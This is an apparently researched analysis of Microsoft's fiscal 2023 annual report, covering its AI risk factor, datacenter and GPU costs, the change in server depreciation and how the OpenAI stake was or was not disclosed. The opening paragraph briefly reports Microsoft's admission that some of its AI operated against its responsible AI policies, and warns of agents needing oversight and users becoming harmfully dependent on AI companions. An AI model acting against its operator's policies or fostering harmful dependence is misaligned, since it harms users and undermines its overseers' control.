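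The AI risk factor is now about 400 words long, and much of the new material concerns products that barely existed in 2023. Microsoft warns that people may have to oversee agents (AI systems that act on their own) and that users may become dependent on AI companions in harmful ways. It expects governments to disagree about how to handle such problems. Microsoft no longer names OpenAI in the risk factor and refers only to "third parties".

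Microsoft's most important change is to admit that some of its AI has operated in ways "inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". A company has little reason to write that unless it is true, so the admission is more informative than further warnings about what may happen. But the risk factor doesn't include what went wrong, how often or at what cost, so a shareholder can't tell from it whether the cases were a few embarrassing answers or something much worse.

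## What did the filing show of the cost of AI infrastructure and the OpenAI investment?

### Land, power and chips

Generative AI needs far more computing power than most of the software Microsoft sold before it, and the fiscal 2023 filing added several passages about where that power would come from. In 2022, Microsoft warned that its datacenters depended on predictable energy and networking supplies. In 2023, it added "permitted and buildable land" and servers, "including graphics processing units" (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running models like OpenAI's. The longer list appears in a risk factor on outages and again in management's discussion, just after a reference to "the growing demand for AI services".

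A shortage of GPUs would limit how much AI Microsoft could sell. In another risk factor, Microsoft warned that its competitors use some of the same suppliers of hardware components. It did not name a chip supplier in these passages or say whether it was already short of GPUs.

In the new item on competition in AI, Microsoft wrote that it would "bear significant development and operational costs" to build and support its AI products. In the item just before it, Microsoft described its older business, in which it pays to develop a program and recovers the cost by selling licenses. Another copy of a finished program costs almost nothing to make, but a chatbot uses computing power every time somebody asks it a question, so its operational costs grow with use. Microsoft did not explain this difference to investors or estimate what an answer from Bing Chat or Copilot cost.

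In management's discussion, Microsoft warned that its investments in "cloud and AI infrastructure and devices" would keep raising its operating costs and "may decrease our operating margins". It gave much the same warning in 2022 without mentioning AI. In Item 1A, it stated more bluntly that the cost of cloud infrastructure "will reduce the operating margins we have previously achieved".

In Item 1 in both 2022 and 2023, Microsoft presented its datacenters as a way to save money, because large ones provide computing at a much lower cost per unit than small ones. This is consistent with the warnings, since the total bill can rise even as each unit of computing gets cheaper, if AI needs enough extra units.

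### What Microsoft spent and what it had promised to spend

Microsoft (2023) reported capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as datacenters and servers) of $28.1 billion for fiscal 2023, up 18 percent from $23.9 billion the year before. Growth was only slightly higher than the 16 percent of fiscal 2022, so this figure does not show an AI boom. Microsoft had announced most of its generative AI products only in the second half of the fiscal year, and datacenters take a long time to build.

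Two less prominent figures grew faster. The property and equipment on Microsoft's balance sheet rose 29 percent to $95.6 billion, even after a year's depreciation. Capital expenditure can't account for all of that increase. Part of the rest is probably finance leases, which Microsoft counts as property but pays for over many years. At the end of June 2023, Microsoft was also owed $9.2 billion in connection with "activities to facilitate the purchase of server components", up about 50 percent from $6.1 billion a year earlier. This suggests that it was arranging to buy many more server parts.

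Management's discussion includes a table of payments that Microsoft had already committed to make. Apart from debt, it has three categories:

| Commitment on June 30, 2023 | Due in fiscal 2024 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $12.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Leases, including interest | $6.0 billion | $73.9 billion | $79.8 billion |
| Purchases | $64.7 billion | $3.1 billion | $67.8 billion |

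More than nine-tenths of the lease commitments, which cover offices and research facilities as well as datacenters, was due after fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the purchase commitments were due during fiscal 2024, and that year's portion was more than twice what Microsoft spent on property and equipment in fiscal 2023. But some of those purchases are ordinary running costs, so the comparison is only weak evidence that spending was about to jump.

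None of these figures isolates AI, partly because a datacenter can serve Outlook, Xbox and GPT-4 at the same time, and any division of its cost among them would be somewhat arbitrary. Microsoft also stated that it did not allocate assets to its three business segments, even in internal reporting. It attributed the 11 percent rise in research and development expenses to cloud engineering and LinkedIn. An investor could see that Microsoft was spending heavily, partly because of AI, but not whether AI accounted for a tenth of the spending or half.

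### How longer-lived servers raised profit

Microsoft spreads the cost of a server evenly over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation, rather than deducting the full cost from profit in the year of purchase. A server that costs $6,000 and is expected to last four years reduces profit by $1,500 a year. If Microsoft expects the same server to last six years, the annual charge falls to $1,000. The total cost is the same, but reported profit is higher in the first four years and lower in the last two.

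In July 2022, Microsoft raised the estimated useful life of its servers and network equipment from four years to six. It cited better technology and software that let it run the equipment more efficiently. The change added $3.7 billion to operating income and $3.0 billion to net income in fiscal 2023.

Operating income rose 6 percent, from $83.4 billion in fiscal 2022 to $88.5 billion. Without the $3.7 billion from the change, it would have risen about 2 percent, to $84.8 billion. Diluted earnings per share rose three cents to $9.68. The change added 40 cents to that figure, and without it earnings per share would have fallen by about 4 percent.

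The effect also appears in the cash flow statement, where depreciation, amortization and other items fell from $14.5 billion to $13.9 billion in a year when Microsoft's property and equipment grew by more than a quarter. The $3.7 billion is an underestimate, because Microsoft calculated it from equipment it already owned on June 30, 2022, and servers it bought during fiscal 2023 benefited as well.

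Microsoft disclosed all this clearly, in management's discussion and again in the notes. Its choice of adjusted figures is more questionable. Microsoft published an adjusted operating income that excluded the $1.2 billion charge for layoffs and related costs, which raised growth from 6 percent to 8 percent. It did not make a similar adjustment for the longer server lives, which had increased profit by three times the amount of that charge. In Microsoft's favor, the adjusted measure also did not remove the effect of the strong dollar, which had reduced operating income growth by 6 percentage points. The 2 percent figure therefore fairly shows the effect of the accounting change, but it is a poor measure of how the business was performing.

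Microsoft made the decision four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have been meant to disguise the cost of the AI boom, but the decision matters more as Microsoft buys more AI hardware. A GPU may run for six years but become uneconomic much sooner if newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Microsoft would then have to expense the remaining cost earlier than planned.

### Looking for the OpenAI stake

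The notes to Microsoft's fiscal 2023 accounts do not name OpenAI, though they give considerable detail on other subjects. For example, they describe 46 mobile phone lawsuits that Microsoft took on when it bought Nokia's phone business, nearly all by people who allege that radiation from the handsets caused brain tumors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because lawsuits have their own disclosure rules.

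Microsoft's equity investments, where a stake in OpenAI would be expected to appear, rose from $6.9 billion to $9.9 billion in the year of the new deal. About three-quarters of that increase came from other companies' shares. The note on investments divided the total into shares with a quoted market price, which rose from about $0.5 billion to $2.7 billion, and "Other", which rose from $6.4 billion to $7.2 billion. OpenAI was private and had no quoted share price, so the increase in quoted shares could not have come from it.

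The stake's exact value can't be worked out from what remains, because "Other" combines many holdings and several accounting methods. One is the equity method, used for companies the investor can influence but does not control. If an investor pays $100 for 30 percent of a company that then loses $50, the investor records a $15 loss and reduces the stake on its balance sheet to $85. A rise in the company's market value does not by itself increase that figure.

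The note still allows a rough upper limit on the stake's recorded value. Of the $7.2 billion in "Other", Microsoft held $4.2 billion at cost, adjusted for price changes and impairments. That leaves about $3.0 billion for all its equity-method investments and certain holdings measured at net asset value. Later filings show that Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. If it already did so in June 2023 and recorded the stake in this line, the stake was on its books at no more than about $3.0 billion, far below the $13 billion it had committed by then. Microsoft had probably not yet paid most of the $13 billion, and its share of OpenAI's losses would have reduced the balance further, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

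The unpaid part of the OpenAI investment is just as hard to find. The table of commitments has no line for promised investments in other companies. Under "Other Planned Uses of Capital", Microsoft gave the price of the Activision Blizzard takeover, $95.00 a share, but did not mention OpenAI.

Soon afterward in the filing, Microsoft stated that it had no related-party transactions, or arrangements with entities outside its consolidated accounts, that were "reasonably likely to materially affect liquidity or the availability of capital resources". Liquidity here means having enough cash to pay the bills. The statement was accurate, since Microsoft had $111.3 billion in cash and short-term investments and had generated $87.6 billion from its operations that year. But it rules out only dealings large enough to affect Microsoft's ability to fund itself, so Microsoft could still have had important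 dealings with OpenAI.

### What later filings disclosed

Microsoft has since disclosed much of this. In its fiscal 2025 10-K, it reported total funding commitments to OpenAI of $13 billion and confirmed that it used the equity method. In the 10-Q for the quarter ending in September 2025, it reported having paid $11.6 billion of that total, so some of the money was still outstanding more than two years after the fiscal 2023 filing.

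Losses from the OpenAI investment reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter, compared with $523 million in the same quarter of 2024. In all of fiscal 2023, the miscellaneous line of other income and expenses, where such losses would normally appear, showed a net loss of only $223 million, including unrelated items.

Microsoft recorded a large gain from OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, which converted OpenAI's for-profit arm into a more conventional company with ordinary shares. Microsoft then held about 27 percent, which it valued at roughly $135 billion. In the following quarter, the investment added a net $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income. The gain arose, although Microsoft had sold nothing, because its percentage of OpenAI fell as other investors put in money at high prices, and the equity method treats such a fall much like the sale of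 part of a stake.

These swings came from the accounting as much as from the business. A shareholder who saw only the quarterly profits might think that OpenAI had badly hurt Microsoft in September and greatly helped it by December. Microsoft now publishes adjusted profits that exclude OpenAI's effect, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that the losses were real.

### Was the investment too small to explain?

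Microsoft's best defense of its 2023 accounts is that the OpenAI investment was not material. The full $10 billion commitment equaled about 2.4 percent of Microsoft's $412 billion in total assets, and the amount on the balance sheet was probably well under 1 percent. SEC rules require summarized accounts for companies that an investor accounts for under the equity method, but generally only when they exceed 10 percent of the investor's assets or income, and OpenAI was far below that share of Microsoft's assets.

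The defense is convincing for the numbers. It would have been odd for Microsoft to give its OpenAI investment a separate line on the 2023 balance sheet, because the investment was small beside $95.6 billion of property and equipment.

That explanation works less well for the complete absence of the OpenAI investment from the notes. Microsoft used part of one note to show how it had divided the purchase price of ZeniMax, a games publisher, among ZeniMax's assets. Accounting rules require more detail on a full acquisition than on a minority stake, which explains some of the difference. They do not explain why Microsoft left out even the accounting method it used for its investment in OpenAI, the company behind its main new products.

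Under American accounting rules, a company that an investor accounts for by the equity method is a related party of that investor, and the investor must disclose material transactions between the two. That rule would cover OpenAI's payments for Azure and the revenue that the companies shared. Those sums may have been too small to be material in fiscal 2023, though size is not the only test of materiality.

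Microsoft probably complied with the rules in July 2023, but its disclosure was poor. Two or three sentences stating how much it had committed to OpenAI, how much it had paid and how it accounted for the investment would have answered most of the questions. The case for omitting these details weakened every year. By the September 2025 quarter, OpenAI's losses were reducing Microsoft's earnings by about a tenth.

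### Spending after the filing

Microsoft said in July 2023 that it expected "capital expenditures to increase in coming years" because of growth in its cloud services and its investments in AI infrastructure, but it did not forecast an amount.

| Period | Capital expenditure | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | $23.9 billion | 16 percent |
| Fiscal 2023 | $28.1 billion | 18 percent |
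| Fiscal 2024 | $44.5 billion | 58 percent |
| Fiscal 2025 | $64.6 billion | 45 percent |

In the first half of fiscal 2026 Microsoft spent another $49.3 billion, more than in all of fiscal 2024. These figures exclude finance leases, which would bring the fiscal 2025 total to about $88 billion. The forecast of higher spending was correct, but a rise of only 5 percent a year would also have matched it. An investor who assumed that the growth of the previous two years would continue would have expected about $39 billion for fiscal 2025, $26 billion less than Microsoft spent even without finance leases.

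The warning about margins has so far proved less accurate. Microsoft's operating income rose from 42% of revenue in fiscal 2023 to about 46% in fiscal 2025, despite two years of the spending that was expected to put margins at risk. This is partly because equipment is depreciated over several years, so most of the cost of what Microsoft bought in fiscal 2025 had not yet been deducted from its profits when that year ended.
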